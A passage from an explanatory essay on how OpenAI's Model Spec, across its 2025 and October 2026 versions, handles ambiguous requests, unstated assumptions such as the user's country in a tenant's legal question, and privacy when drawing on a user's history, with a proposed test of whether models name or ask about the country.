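OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The February 2025 version included the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", as listed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. Those are the two best responses when the user hasn't named a country. OpenAI also told models in the October 2025 version to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants (OpenAI, 2025), which applies to the letter to the landlord.

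OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions as well as their literal instructions. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a new subsection on how models should use conversations, memories and other evidence about what a person wants. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the advice on ambiguity, which is to cover all the possibilities if feasible and seek clarification as needed. Models should also use what they know of a user's history without overgeneralising from it, overriding the details of a request or revealing private information.

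*OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) gives an example of the privacy rule. If a user has told ChatGPT in another chat that she is pregnant, and now wants help writing to her colleagues to change the restaurant for a meal, ChatGPT should keep the pregnancy out of the message.

One part of the new advice could make silent substitution worse. According to Mowshowitz, models should use what they know about the user silently or naturally when possible. That suits a restaurant recommendation, where "because you told me in March that you're vegetarian" would be tiresome. In a legal answer, it could hide the assumption the user most needs to check. Naming the country, as in "In Germany, you have to give notice in writing," would show the assumption while still sounding natural, and would reveal nothing private to anyone but the user.

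Anthropic's equivalent document is a constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz says it emphasises character and virtue, while OpenAI's document sets out rules of action. Anthropic's approach presumably leaves a case like the tenant's more to Claude's judgement.

GPT-5.4 fell short of the OpenAI guidelines in WildSEEK, where it gave some American answers without labelling them as American, though fewer than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. This difference doesn't show that written rules work better than appeals to character, because the two models differ in many other ways. Both also came out before the October 2026 changes.

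The guidelines are also hard to break, because they let the model decide when a question is "appropriate" or "needed". In the tenant's case, the model needs to ask whenever it is less than 96% sure of the country, and with the lower stakes, whenever it is less than 50% sure. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's own tests of how well its models follow the Spec. Giving a model a few dozen legal questions that don't mention a country, and scoring whether each reply asks for the country or names the one it assumes, would show whether the guidance on ambiguity has any effect.
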